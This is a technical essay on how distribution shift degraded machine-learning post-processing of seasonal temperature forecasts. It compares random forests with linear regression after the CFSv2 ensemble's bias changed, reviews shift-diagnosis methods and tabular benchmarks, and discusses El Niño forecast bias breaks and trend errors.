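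If linear regression regains its skill after refitting and matches the refitted random forest, the random forest's lead in the test came from the shift. If the random forest stays clearly ahead after both are refitted, its capacity helps in the later period. If neither recovers, the result is ambiguous, because the later weather may be harder to predict, the relation may still be changing within the decade, or the sample may be too small. A recovery would not show whether the climate or the ensemble had changed, because both differ from the training period in every later month.

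This test can be extended by exchanging models, so that one trained on the later period is scored on the earlier one and vice versa, but a change in the inputs alone can then look like a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) reports a simulation in which only the inputs changed. A score based on such exchanges rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the two sets of inputs moved apart, because the exchanged models were extrapolating.

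### Training a classifier to tell the periods apart

A classifier can test whether the inputs have changed. The developer labels each month as hindcast or real-time, trains the classifier to predict the label from the ensemble members and the calendar month, and scores it on years left out of training. If it does no better than chance, the test has found no difference between the two sets of inputs.

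All grid points from the same month must be on the same side of the train-test split, because otherwise the classifier can identify a held-out month from the weather at neighbouring points. The two classes also need equal weight, because with 312 hindcast months and 117 real-time ones, a classifier that always predicted "hindcast" would be right 73% of the time.

As a third precaution, the developer would train a second classifier to tell hindcasts from 1985–1997 apart from hindcasts from 1998–2010, because any two decades differ somewhat through warming and slow natural variations. The split at 2011 would suggest something beyond this usual difference only if its classifier did clearly better than the second one.

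A successful classifier does not prove that the change harmed the forecasts, because the classifier might have detected a shift that has no effect on skill, such as a small change in how the members scatter. It can also miss a harmful change. If the weather becomes 2 °C warmer but the ensemble's forecasts stay the same, the inputs look identical in both periods even though every forecast is now too cold.

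Oda addresses this blind spot with two classifiers. One predicts the period from the inputs alone, and the other from the inputs and the observed outcome. If a forecast of 30 °C used to precede an average temperature of 30 °C and now precedes one of 27.5 °C, knowing the outcome helps to identify the period. Oda therefore measures change in the relation between inputs and outcome by how much lower the second classifier's average logarithmic loss is on held-out data. In theory, this difference is zero if only the inputs have changed, however large that change is.

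With equally weighted periods, the information from the inputs and the extra information from the outcomes add up to at most ln 2, or about 0.69. If the inputs alone provide 0.60, the outcomes can add at most 0.09, even if their relation to the inputs has changed. A small addition from the outcomes is then inconclusive, because the inputs nearly identify the period by themselves. A weak inputs-only classifier can also make a change appear where there is none, and a weak second classifier can hide a real one.

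Oda's measure is defined for categorical outcomes, so the developer would have to sort temperatures into groups such as cold, middle and warm. A bias that rarely moves a month between groups would then be hard to detect. The simulations that varied the sample size used 1,000 to 12,000 cases per period, far more than the 117 real-time months here. Pooling grid points would raise the count but add little independent information. With so few months, the method can probably handle no more than two inputs, the ensemble mean and the season.

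### Splitting the loss between inputs and relation

Classifiers can show that something changed, but a developer also needs to know how much each change reduced skill. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a rise in error into three parts. The method compares the two periods on the inputs they share, because both error rates can be observed only on those inputs.

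For the temperature forecasts, the procedure would be:

1. Score the frozen model on the 63 validation months and the 117 test months. The training months are unsuitable, because overfitting would make the earlier error look too small.
2. Train a classifier to estimate, for each month, the probability p that its inputs come from the later period, adjusted as if both periods were the same size.
3. Weight each earlier month by p and each later month by 1 − p. Months that could belong to either period then count most, and those typical of only one count little.
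4. Calculate four average errors: (A) earlier months without weights, (B) earlier months with weights, (C) later months with weights and (D) later months without weights.

The total rise, D − A, is the sum of three differences. B − A is the part due to difficult but familiar inputs becoming more frequent. C − B is the part due to a changed relation, because B and C use comparable inputs and only the errors that go with them differ. D − C is the part due to inputs that were rare or absent before.

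Linear regression's national squared error rose from 2.14 °C² in validation (A) to 3.57 °C² in the test (D). Calculating B and C requires the monthly forecasts, so the values used here are invented. If B were 2.30 °C² and C were 3.30 °C², the 1.43 °C² rise would consist of 0.16 from familiar but difficult inputs, 1.00 from a changed relation and 0.27 from new inputs.

Cai and colleagues tested their method on shifts they had created. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, withholding people's level of education. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the loss to a changed relation between the inputs and employment. When they added education to the inputs and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. An apparent change in the relation may therefore come from a missing input whose distribution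 differs between the two settings. In forecasting, that input could be the ensemble's initial soil moisture.

The split becomes unreliable when the inputs barely overlap. Suppose July forecasts ranged from 27 to 31 °C in the hindcasts, and a new warm bias of 2.5 °C moved the range to 29.5–33.5 °C. The two periods can then be compared only between 29.5 and 31 °C. The method attributes the added error in that range mainly to a changed relation between forecasts and observations, and may attribute errors on hotter forecasts to new inputs, although the same bias caused both.

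Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is undefined where the inputs from the two periods do not overlap. The earlier data contain no outcomes for a forecast of 33 °C, for example, so they are equally consistent with any assumed value. Their alternative pairs inputs from the two periods, keeping the overall distance between paired inputs small, and compares the outcomes within each pair. This measure is defined even without overlap, but it may classify a forecast bias differently from the usual measure. If it pairs each later forecast with an earlier one 2.5 °C cooler, the outcomes agree and the whole bias counts as a change in the inputs. The results depend on the chosen definition, and a developer would still have to look for the physical cause.

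Some methods estimate one part of the loss by elimination. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), a paper on credit-risk models, tests for a changed mix of cases, then for changed inputs, and attributes the remaining gap to the model itself. With only 117 test months, that remainder would also include a good deal of random variation, which a developer could mistake for a fault in the model.

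National averages can also hide a local failure, as they partly did for Texas and Florida. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) searches for any sufficiently large subgroup whose error rose by more than a chosen tolerance, and tests separately for changed inputs and for a changed relation between inputs and outcome. For forecasters, the subgroups could be regions or seasons, with the minimum size and tolerance fixed in advance. This would replace picking regions by eye from a map of test scores.

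When the search finds such a subgroup, a second stage tests whether a change in a few named inputs could explain the loss, and keeps every explanation it cannot reject. With a small sample, it cannot reject most explanations, so a long list may only mean that there are too few months of data. The significance tests would also need to be adapted to weather data, in which thousands of grid points share the same few months.

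## Why the random forest lost less skill than linear regression and the ensemble mean

Whatever its cause, the bias after 2010 affects each predictor according to how that predictor combines its inputs. Suppose every ensemble member becomes d degrees warmer while the weather and all other inputs stay the same. The ensemble mean also rises by d degrees. A linear regression's forecast changes by d times the sum of its weights on the members. A random forest's forecast changes only if the offset pushes an input across a split point, and it always stays within the range of outcomes in the training data.

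These rules could explain why the random forest lost less skill, but the forest also relied on different inputs and trained on far more cases than each linear equation did. The published results do not fully separate these explanations, and some of those results suggest that tree-based models are not especially robust.

### How an offset moves each forecast

Write w₁ to w₂₄ for a linear regression's weights on the 24 members. If every member rises by d, the output rises by

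d × (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₂₄) = d × W

If the forecasts were previously unbiased, R² falls by W²d² divided by the variance of the observations. With W = 0.64, this loss is 41% of the ensemble mean's.

If the members shift by different amounts, linear regression multiplies each shift by that member's weight. Members of one ensemble are very similar, so least squares can give them large weights of opposite sign. With weights of 1.3 and −0.4 on two members, an offset of 2.5 °C in both moves the output by 2.25 °C, but the same offset in only the first moves it by 3.25 °C.

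A random forest's prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes in its training data, as *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out:

prediction = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + aₙyₙ

Here y₁ to yₙ are the training outcomes. The weights a₁ to aₙ are never negative and add up to one, so the prediction cannot fall outside the range of the training outcomes. An offset changes the prediction only by changing which training cases receive weight. *ForeCal* (2024), which uses random forests to adjust the probabilities that neural networks produce, relies on this limited range to keep its output between 0 and 1. Neural networks can predict values outside the range of their training outcomes, and so can boosted trees, because they add up the outputs of successive trees.

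In a numerical example for one location in July, the ensemble mean in four training years was 27, 28, 29 and 30 °C, and the observed temperatures were 27.6, 28.0, 29.0 and 29.4 °C. Least squares gives the forecast 28.5 + 0.64 × (ensemble mean − 28.5), so W is 0.64. As *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) describes, a regression tree places its thresholds midway between training cases, here at 27.5, 28.5 and 29.5 °C. A fully grown tree returns the observed temperature from the single training July in each interval.

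Suppose the ensemble mean for a new July is 28.2 °C without any offset. The table shows how far each forecast moves when an offset is added to every member.

| Offset (°C) | Ensemble mean (°C) | Linear regression (°C) | Single tree (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The tree's prediction does not change with the smallest offset, changes too much with the next one, and cannot rise above 29.4 °C however large the offset. It can also change more than linear regression's prediction. If the forecast without the offset were 27.2 °C, an offset of 2.5 °C would change the tree's prediction by 1.8 °C and linear regression's by 1.6 °C. A forest averages many trees with different thresholds, which smooths the steps but does not remove the upper limit.

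### Why linear regression passed on so much of the bias

The linear regressions in the US study probably had weights that added up to nearly one. Orlova and colleagues trained their models on actual temperatures rather than departures from normal because they found this improved performance. Most of the variation in actual temperatures comes from the seasonal cycle, which the ensemble forecasts well. Least squares therefore chooses weights that reproduce the seasonal cycle, even if the ensemble is much less reliable at predicting whether a given July will be unusually warm.

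Suppose the seasonal cycle contributes 49 °C² to the variance of the ensemble mean, which corresponds to a range of about 20 °C between winter and summer, and departures from the cycle contribute 4 °C². If the best weight is 1 for the seasonal cycle and 0.64 for the departures, a regression that fits a single weight to both will use (49 × 1 + 4 × 0.64) / 53, or 0.97. An offset of 2.5 °C in the ensemble mean then moves the forecast by 2.4 °C, compared with 1.6 °C for a regression trained on departures alone.

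The temperatures observed 12 and 24 months earlier also contain the seasonal cycle, so a model could give them some of the weight it would otherwise put on the ensemble members. They seem to have done little to limit linear regression's loss of skill, because adding the observed inputs barely changed its test score.

The regional scores fit this account. In Texas, oracle bias correction showed that a constant bias added 1.35 to the ensemble mean's squared error, in units of the observations' variance. With W = 1, the same bias would add the same amount to linear regression's error, which rose by 1.78 between validation and test. In Florida, the bias would add 0.59, and the error rose by 1.14. The rest of each rise must have other causes, such as a weaker relation between the forecasts and the weather. Unequal shifts among the members are unlikely to be the main other cause nationally, because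 replacing the members with their mean hardly changed linear regression's test score.

The random forest's error rose by 0.65 in Texas and 0.25 in Florida. Even if the offset caused all of this rise, it moved the forest's output only about 69% as much as it moved the ensemble mean in Texas and 65% as much in Florida. These percentages assume that the whole bias appeared after 2010, that the variance of the observations stayed the same and that the rest of the forest's error did not shrink.

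### How much the forest's output limits could have helped

A tree's step-like output gives little protection against biased inputs when the training set is this large. A fully grown tree trained on hundreds of thousands of cases has very closely spaced thresholds, so an offset of 2.5 °C is likely to cross many of them. Within the range of its training data, the forest can therefore respond to a biased input almost as closely as a smooth curve would.

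The upper limit on the output is also weak when one forest covers the whole country, because its training outcomes range from northern winters to desert summers. A forecast for Texas could be several degrees too warm and still be well within that range.

The forest could have had tighter limits for individual places and seasons. If a tree first uses past temperatures and location to separate Texas summers from other cases, its later splits can only lead to outcomes from Texas summers, so an offset in the ensemble cannot move the forecast as far. The protection would then come as much from the inputs that did not shift as from the limits.

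### Inputs that did not shift

Past observations do not depend on CFSv2, so the switch from hindcasts to real-time forecasts could not bias them. They also rise as the climate warms, although with a delay of up to two years. A model that relies on them should therefore lose less skill when the ensemble changes.

The validation scores suggest that the random forest relied on past temperatures much more than linear regression did. Orlova and colleagues added the inputs in groups and scored the models at each step:

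| Inputs | Linear regression, R² | Linear regression, squared error (°C²) | Random forest, R² | Random forest, squared error (°C²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble members | 0.35 | 2.19 | 0.11 | 2.85 |
| Past temperatures added | 0.37 | 2.12 | 0.30 | 2.35 |
| Rainfall, humidity and pressure variables added | 0.36 | 2.14 | 0.30 | 2.33 |

The random forest also had the encoded location in all three rows. Even before the test period, adding past temperatures helped it mostly by reducing its largest errors, at a minority of grid points. Its median R² barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.36, but the 90th percentile of its squared error across grid points fell from 4.87 to 3.70 °C².

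This is indirect evidence, because the scores come from years before the ensemble changed. A test score for a forest without past temperatures would show how much those temperatures helped after 2010, but Orlova and colleagues don't report one.

Another comparison from the test period suggests that the random forest needed the separate ensemble members to outperform linear regression. When Orlova and colleagues replaced the 24 members with the ensemble mean and kept all other inputs, the forest's squared error rose from 3.17 to 3.57 °C², about the same as linear regression's 3.55 °C². The forest still had past observations, the encoded location, pooled training data and a limited output range, but these alone did not give it a lower error than linear regression. Including the ensemble's standard deviation as well as the mean left the error almost unchanged, at 3.56 °C².

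The random forest may have used the separate ensemble members to rely more on those started later, which were more accurate. If those members also shifted less between the hindcast and real-time years, relying on them would have reduced the forest's bias. Comparing each member's bias in the two periods would test this.

The forest with only the ensemble mean still had a higher average R² than linear regression (0.10 compared with 0.06). R² gives more weight to errors in steadier climates, so the forest probably kept some advantage there. It may also have lost less skill than linear regression since validation, but this is unknown without validation scores for these versions.

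### One forest for the whole country

The random forest pooled all grid points, which gave it 815,226 training cases, while each linear equation had 249. The larger sample could make the forest's estimates less noisy, though not by nearly as much as one would expect from the number of cases.

Pooling can also make a forest more sensitive to an offset. A forest trained only on one site in Texas cannot predict a July warmer than the hottest one in its training data, but a pooled forest can because it also has training cases from hotter places. It may treat a falsely warm Texas forecast like a correct forecast for Arizona.

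Pooling alone would probably not have protected linear regression from the bias. Differences between warm and cold places would add to the variance that the ensemble forecasts well, so the weights in a pooled equation would again add up to nearly one. The equation would be less noisy but would still pass on almost all of the bias.

The location encoding accounts for about half of the forest's lead over linear regression in the test. A pooled forest had a squared error of 3.17 °C² with the encoding, 3.28 °C² with plain latitude and longitude, and 3.37 °C² without location information, compared with 3.57 °C² for linear regression. Without location information, the forest had the same kinds of input as linear regression, so the remaining lead of 0.20 °C² must come from pooling, from the trees or from both.

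This comparison assumes that linear regression used a separate equation at each grid point. Orlova and colleagues state that it did, but they count 200 × 3,274 training samples for linear regression in a resampling experiment, which implies one equation for all points. The temperature scores suggest separate equations. Adding latitude and longitude, or the encoded location, did not change linear regression's test error of 3.57 °C². Location is constant at a single grid point, so it cannot improve a separate equation, but it would very likely have changed the error of a single equation fitted to all points.

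### Other forecasts from the same study

The forecasts of the 90th percentile of temperature offer a partial test of pooling, because Orlova and colleagues trained a separate forest for them at every grid point. A quantile forest grows its trees in the usual way but keeps all the training outcomes. For a new case, it weights each outcome by how often the trees place it in the same leaf as the new case, then returns the 90th percentile of the weighted outcomes. Like an ordinary forest, it therefore can't predict a value outside the range of its training outcomes.

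The table compares these scores with those for the monthly temperature forecasts and for the forecasts of cold, middle and warm categories. All the scores are from the test periods.

| Forecast | Ensemble | Linear model | Random forest | Training of the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, squared error (°C²) | CFSv2 | 3.57 | 3.17 | All points together |
| Temperature, squared error (°C²) | NASA-GMAO | 3.10 | 3.03 | All points together |
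| Category, correct | CFSv2 | 57.34% | 58.07% | All points together |
| Category, correct | NASA-GMAO | 58.97% | 58.78% | All points together |
| 90th percentile, quantile loss | CFSv2 | 0.318 | 0.320 | Each point separately |
| 90th percentile, quantile loss | NASA-GMAO | 0.341 | 0.318 | Each point separately |

With CFSv2, separate forests did no better than linear models at forecasting the 90th percentile. This weakens the claim that trees are inherently robust and is consistent with the advantage coming from pooling. The NASA result supports the claim, because separate forests beat linear models there by 0.023, many times the standard errors of 0.001 to 0.002. Even with CFSv2, the forests did better at the worst grid points. The worst tenth of points had losses above 0.384 for the forests and above 0.407 for the linear models.

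Quantile loss also penalizes a warm bias less than a cold one. It adds only 0.1 for each degree that a forecast is too high, so a warm offset of 2.5 °C can raise it by at most 0.25, while a cold offset of the same size can raise it by up to 2.25. If the ensemble ran too warm, this main problem would barely affect the score, and a tie between the models would be weak evidence about their robustness.

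The category forecasts come from the same pooled forest, so they do not test the effect of pooling. They show that the forest's advantage lay mostly in avoiding large errors, which count heavily in squared error but may not change a category. With CFSv2, squared error at the worst tenth of grid points exceeded 4.63 °C² for the forest and 5.41 °C² for linear regression. With the NASA ensemble, these thresholds were almost equal, at 4.25 and 4.26 °C², and linear regression matched the forest in placing months in the right category.

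The NASA ensemble mean had also failed less badly in the test. A forest that mainly helps when the ensemble becomes unreliable would produce this pattern. But the pattern could easily be a coincidence, because there are only two ensembles, and they also differ in size and in how NASA and NCEP create the members.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The original temperature task is missing two comparisons, a linear regression trained on all grid points together and a random forest trained separately at each point. Both would use the same 24 members and nine past observations, without location information, so that their errors could be compared with the pooled forest's 3.37 °C² and linear regression's 3.57 °C².

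If the separate forests also scored about 3.4 °C², the trees would account for the remaining lead. If they scored about 3.6 °C² or worse and the pooled linear regression scored about 3.4 °C², pooling would account for it. If both new models did badly, that would mean the forest needed pooled data to work well. A single linear equation for the whole country cannot correct biases that differ from place to place, so a fairer version would give each grid point its own constant and share only the weights.

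A less demanding experiment would measure sensitivity to the offset directly. A developer would add 2.5 °C to every member in the validation months, leave the past observations unchanged and rerun the trained models. The change in each model's forecast at each grid point would show how much of the offset the model passes on. Repeating this with other offsets, including negative ones, would show at which offsets the forest's output stops changing.

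Orlova and colleagues could have run this experiment before looking at any real-time forecasts. It would have shown which model would lose the most skill if the forecasts were biased, though it would not have predicted the bias in Texas.

### When the same limits make trees fail

A random forest cannot tell a false warm forecast from a correct forecast of record heat. Suppose that in the July example the climate warms and the ensemble has no bias, so that its forecasts of 30, 31 and 32 °C are all exactly right. Linear regression and the tree, both trained on the same four Julys as before, then give the following forecasts:

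| Ensemble mean and observed temperature (°C) | Linear regression (°C) | Error (°C) | Single tree (°C) | Error (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29.5 | −0.5 | 29.4 | −0.6 |
| 31 | 30.1 | −0.9 | 29.4 | −1.6 |
| 32 | 30.7 | −1.3 | 29.4 | −2.6 |

Each further degree of warming adds 1 °C to the tree's error but only 0.36 °C to linear regression's. The ensemble mean, which was the most exposed to a false offset, has no error here. Some of the forest's remaining loss in Texas could come from this kind of error, since temperatures there were more extreme in the test period than in the training period. The pooled training data make that less likely, except in the hottest parts of the country.

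*Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* describes a real case in which random forests trained on earlier years predicted each year's corn yield. Some years were hotter and drier than any training year, so the forests had to predict outside the range of their training data.

Simulations show the same weakness. *Progression* (2024) trained four methods on samples of 1,000 cases and tested them on inputs far beyond the training range. The ordinary random forest did worst in every scenario. A local linear forest did much better because it fits a sloping line through similar training cases instead of averaging them, so it can continue a trend.

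Fitting a linear trend first and training a forest on the remaining errors removes the limit on the output, but it also makes the model more sensitive to a false offset, because the linear part passes on the bias. The choice between this model and a forest alone depends on whether unusually warm forecasts are more likely to come from a warming climate or from a fault in the ensemble.

### Tree, linear and neural models on other time-ordered data

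Benchmarks from other fields do not show that random forests are generally the most robust models when data change over time. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) collected eight industrial data sets for *TabReD* and split each by date, so that every model trained on earlier cases and predicted later ones. They tuned most models on a validation period and averaged the test results over 15 random starts. One data set is close to weather post-processing because the task is to predict temperature from station measurements and physics-based forecasts.

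The table gives each model's average rank across the eight data sets and its root-mean-square error on three of them. Lower is better for both measures. The targets for house prices and delivery times are on transformed scales.

| Model | Average rank | Temperature | Moscow house prices | Grocery delivery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 2.9 | 1.467 | 0.242 | 0.547 |
| Simple neural network | 5.0 | 1.547 | 0.251 | 0.550 |
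| Random forest | 7.8 | 1.584 | 0.264 | 0.596 |
| Linear model | 8.8 | 1.768 | 0.251 | 0.558 |

The random forest had a 10% lower error than the linear model on temperature, but did worse on house prices and delivery times. A forest cannot predict prices above those in its training data, which could hurt it if prices rose past that range, though Rubachev and colleagues did not test this explanation. Boosted trees did much better than the random forest on all three, so results for one kind of tree model do not carry over to another.

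These scores measure accuracy on later data, not how much skill each model lost. In a separate experiment, Rubachev and colleagues compared tests on later data with tests on randomly chosen cases, using the same training, validation and test set sizes for both. XGBoost's lead over neural networks shrank on most data sets when the test cases came from later dates. The researchers suggest that boosted trees may be less robust to shifts, or may gain more from random splits, which place training and test cases close together in time.

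Orlova and colleagues recommend methods designed to be robust to drift as a next step. Rubachev and colleagues tried two such methods on a simple neural network, and neither did better overall than the plain network. DeepCORAL trains the network to represent data from different periods similarly, and the other method retrains the network's last layer on the most recent fifth of the training data.

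Methods that predict from similar past cases also did less well on these data than on earlier benchmarks. A random forest is related to these methods because it averages the outcomes of training cases that fall in the same leaves as the new case. *TabDivER* (2026) attributes the difficulty to old cases that look similar to the new one but have outdated outcomes. Its method selects a more varied set of past cases for TabPFN-v2, a neural network pretrained to predict outcomes in new tables from examples. On six of the TabReD data sets, this raised the average R² only from 0.495 to 0.508.

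The choice of training period can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) reran 11 neural and boosted-tree models on TabReD and changed only how they split the pre-test data into training and validation sets. The original benchmark trained on the oldest data and validated on the most recent. Cai and Ye trained on the most recent data and validated on older cases, which improved performance by 2.18% on average. All 11 models improved, and the three boosted-tree models gained between 2.06% and 2.37%.

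In a further comparison of three neural models, Cai and Ye moved the training data closer to the test period while keeping the validation and test data the same. This improved performance by 1.62%. The test of the US temperature models began more than five years after their training data ended, so training on data up to 2010 might have helped them follow a gradual change. It would have helped less with a bias that first appeared in the real-time forecasts, because the added years would still have been hindcasts.

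*Beyond IID* (2026), the largest recent comparison, covers 142 data sets and 11 models, including linear models, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. For time-ordered data, it trains models on everything before a chosen date, tests them on the period after that date, and repeats this for several dates. It leaves out time-series forecasting, so its results apply only loosely to weather.

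It mainly compares pretrained models such as TabPFN with models trained from scratch. The pretrained models appeared to do worse on time-ordered data, but time order no longer had a significant effect once the analysis accounted for the number of training cases. More than half of the time-ordered data sets had over 100,000 training cases, compared with 8% of the others, and the pretrained models did poorly on large data sets of any kind. The US temperature study similarly confounds the type of model with the amount of training data.

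## El Niño forecasts whose biases changed between periods

El Niño is a warming of the central and eastern tropical Pacific that happens every few years, and La Niña is the opposite cooling. Both affect weather across much of the world, so seasonal forecasts depend heavily on predicting them. Forecasters usually track them with the Niño3.4 index, the average sea surface temperature between 5°N and 5°S and between 170°W and 120°W. A common definition of an event is a three-month average of the index more than 0.5 °C above or below normal. A warm bias of that size can make a forecast of near-normal temperatures look like a forecast of El Niño.

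Some biases in El Niño forecasts changed within the hindcast years, while the forecast model stayed the same. These forecasts therefore give clearer evidence than the US temperature scores, which could not show whether the climate or the ensemble had changed.

### The CFSv2 break of 1999

CFSv2, which supplied the inputs for the US temperature models, ran too cold in the Niño3.4 region in its hindcasts for 1982–1998 and too warm in those for 1999–2009. The bias changed because the reanalysis that provided its starting data began to include measurements from ATOVS, a new set of satellite instruments, in late 1998. These measurements altered the reanalysis's atmosphere, which affected its ocean and made the tropical Pacific warmer in the starting data from 1999.

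Barnston and Tippett (2013), in *Predictions of Nino3.4 SST in CFSv1 and CFSv2*, treat this warming as spurious. Observed temperatures in the region fell slightly around that time, and the warming did not appear with independent ocean data. In forecasts started between August and October, the warming was already present in the first month and grew in later months.

Barnston and Tippett compared CFSv2 with its predecessor, CFSv1, on hindcasts for 1982–2009, covering every calendar month and lead times of up to nine months. CFSv1 had a smaller break than CFSv2, with its forecasts becoming colder from 1991. NOAA, the US agency that runs both systems, linked CFSv1's break to a large increase in ocean observations around 1990. For each system, Barnston and Tippett calculated separate average forecasts for the periods before and after the break, then subtracted each average from the forecasts in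 that period. The errors here are in standard deviations.

| System | Correlation, before correction | Correlation, after correction | Root-mean-square error, before | Root-mean-square error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFSv1 | 0.833 | 0.870 | 1.14 | 0.58 |
| CFSv2 | 0.775 | 0.880 | 1.09 | 0.49 |

Before the correction, CFSv2, the newer system, had a lower correlation with observations than CFSv1. The correction raised CFSv2's correlation in all 108 combinations of target month and lead time, and the overall gain was statistically significant (p = 0.02). CFSv2's correlation was then 0.01 higher than CFSv1's. That difference was not significant (p = 0.40), but CFSv2's root-mean-square error was significantly lower.

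The break also distorted how CFSv2 compared with CFSv1 in different seasons. El Niño is hard to predict through the northern spring, and CFSv2 did better than CFSv1 at long-range forecasts across it, such as a forecast for July made in February. CFSv2 did worse at easier forecasts, such as a forecast for January made in August, when the break in its starting data was pronounced. That disadvantage disappeared after the correction.

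The fall in root-mean-square error probably overstates the effect of the breaks. Squared error fell by about 0.95 in both systems, even though CFSv1's break was much smaller. If the breaks alone caused the changes in correlation, they would have added only about 0.1 to CFSv1's squared error and 0.3 to CFSv2's. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from removing a constant bias, which an ordinary correction would also have done.

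### Why one average correction fits neither period

Suppose a forecast model runs 0.5 °C too cold for 17 years and 0.5 °C too warm for the next 11. Its average error over all 28 years is −0.11 °C. Subtracting that average leaves an error of −0.39 °C in the early years and +0.61 °C in the later ones. These errors average to zero over the whole record, so checking the average would not reveal them. A new forecast would still be 0.61 °C too warm, which is more than the threshold for El Niño.

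A step in the bias also lowers the correlation, because it adds variation to the forecasts that is unrelated to the ocean. If the step alone lowered CFSv2's correlation from 0.880 to 0.775, its size was about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the corrected forecasts.

Barnston and Tippett made their correction with hindsight, using averages from the same forecasts they then scored, as oracle bias correction does. A forecaster in 1999 would have had no later years to average. When CFSv2 went into operation in 2011, 12 years of hindcasts from after the break were available, and NCEP offered two average forecasts for calibration, one for 1982–2010 and one for 1999–2010. Saha and colleagues recommend the later period for tropical sea surface temperature.

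A shorter average is noisier. Tippett, Trenary and colleagues (2018), in *Sources of Bias in the Monthly CFSv2 Forecast Climatology*, give an average's sampling variance as the variance of the forecast anomalies divided by the number of years, which is 8.3% of the anomaly variance for 12 years and 3.4% for 29. But the 29-year average leaves 17/29 (59%) of the step uncorrected in every later forecast. The 12-year average is therefore better if the step is larger than about 0.38 standard deviations, and CFSv2's step was probably almost three times that.

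Calibration can also introduce errors. Tippett and colleagues found that NCEP's published averages for CFSv2 did not match the hindcasts behind them. NCEP had apparently fitted smooth seasonal curves to data that jump at the end of each month, when the first target month changes. The averages for March land temperatures differed by more than 5 °C in some parts of the United States between two forecasts started six hours apart, on either side of 1 February.

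### Forecasts that warm faster than observations

Even after the separate corrections, CFSv2's forecasts gradually became warmer relative to observations. Other seasonal systems have similar errors in their forecast trends. Because these systems start each forecast from observed conditions, these errors mean that their biases change over the years.

Patterson, Befort and colleagues (2025), in *The Representation of Surface Temperature Trends in C3S Seasonal Forecast Systems*, compared eight systems over their common hindcast period, 1993–2016. They averaged near-surface temperature between 60°S and 60°N, two to four months after the forecasts started. In winter, the forecasts warmed by an average of 0.21 K per decade, compared with 0.17 in ERA5. In summer, the rates were 0.22 and 0.19. Every system except Japan's warmed faster than observed.

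The difference of 0.04 K per decade in winter adds up to about 0.09 K over the hindcast period. A correction based on the average of those years removes the error in the middle of the period, around 2005. If the trend error continued, winter forecasts for 2025 would be about 0.08 K too warm on average. This is small for a global average, but the errors are much larger in some regions.

#### How a trend error arises

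Forecasts drift towards the model's own climate, so their bias at a given lead time depends on how far they have drifted and on the gap between that climate and the real one. If the same model's climate is 0.5 °C too warm in 1990 and 1.0 °C too warm in 2010, a forecast that has completed 60% of its drift is 0.3 °C too warm in 1990 and 0.6 °C too warm in 2010.

Beverley, Newman and Hoell (2024), in *Climate model trend errors are evident in short-lead seasonal forecasts*, tested this idea with SEAS5, ECMWF's seasonal system. They subtracted its average bias in 1981–1998 from that in 1999–2016, and the resulting map closely resembled the map of its trend errors over the whole period. Across 11 systems, the trend errors also resembled those of climate models that run for decades without starting from observations. Beverley and colleagues conclude that the models' biases respond to changes in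 greenhouse gases and aerosols.

Not all the evidence supports rising greenhouse gases as the cause. *Prediction Challenges From Errors in Tropical Pacific Sea Surface Temperature Trends* (L'Heureux, Tippett and Wang, 2022) describes an earlier study by Shin and Huang that included a model with greenhouse gases fixed at their 1990 level. Its trend error in the tropical Pacific was about as large as those of models with rising concentrations. This is only one model, but its result suggests that the error can occur without rising greenhouse gases. Faults in the simulated clouds, winds or ocean could also make the bias depend on the state of the climate.

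#### Where the errors are largest and how quickly they develop

In northern summer, most systems in Patterson and colleagues' comparison warmed too fast in the tropical Pacific, the tropical Atlantic and the southern mid-latitudes. In winter, the northern mid-latitudes contributed most to the excess global warming.

The winter errors are less certain because the weather varies a lot from year to year. Thomas, Woollings and Dunstone (2025), in *The Role of Internal Variability in Seasonal Hindcast Trend Errors*, built 10,000 possible histories from one system's hindcasts by picking one ensemble member at random for each year. The trends in these histories differed widely at high latitudes but only slightly in the tropical atmosphere. Patterson and colleagues used the same method and found that the observed winter trend in the northern mid-latitudes was within the range of most systems. In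 summer, the observed tropical trend was near or below the bottom of the range for most systems, so chance is less likely to explain that error.

L'Heureux and colleagues compared forecasts of the equatorial Pacific from eight models over 1982–2020. Observed temperatures in the central and eastern Pacific had little or no trend, while the forecast temperatures rose. The error was clear in every model by a lead time of four to five months. In CFSv2 and CCSM4, it appeared at the shortest lead times because both models start from the reanalysis with the 1999 break.

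Errors in the global trend can develop much sooner. Patterson and colleagues found that the trends in the first forecast month were already very similar to those in months two to four. They also compared two versions of the UK Met Office's system, GloSea5 and the slower-warming GloSea6. The two versions' trends differed only slightly on the first day, but the gap widened quickly during the first week. Different starting data alone would probably not produce that growth.

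The choice of years may also matter. The period 1993–2016 includes 1998–2012, when global warming was unusually slow, partly because of natural variations in the Pacific. The SEAS5 hindcasts start in 1981, and over this longer period they still warmed too fast in winter but too slowly in summer.

#### False alarms for El Niño

A warming trend error can make raw temperature forecasts better or worse. L'Heureux and colleagues found that errors grew over time in models that were too warm and shrank in models that were too cold. A fixed bias correction, which subtracts each model's earlier average error, leaves the later forecasts from both kinds of model too warm.

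L'Heureux and colleagues then counted the months in which a model forecast El Niño conditions that did not occur. After 2000, models and lead times with larger trend errors had more of these false alarms, with a correlation of 0.82, or 0.93 without the two models affected by the 1999 break. Before 2000, there was little relation between them. This suggests that the later correlation did not arise only because trend errors and false alarms each increased with lead time for separate reasons, since that should have produced a correlation in the earlier period too.

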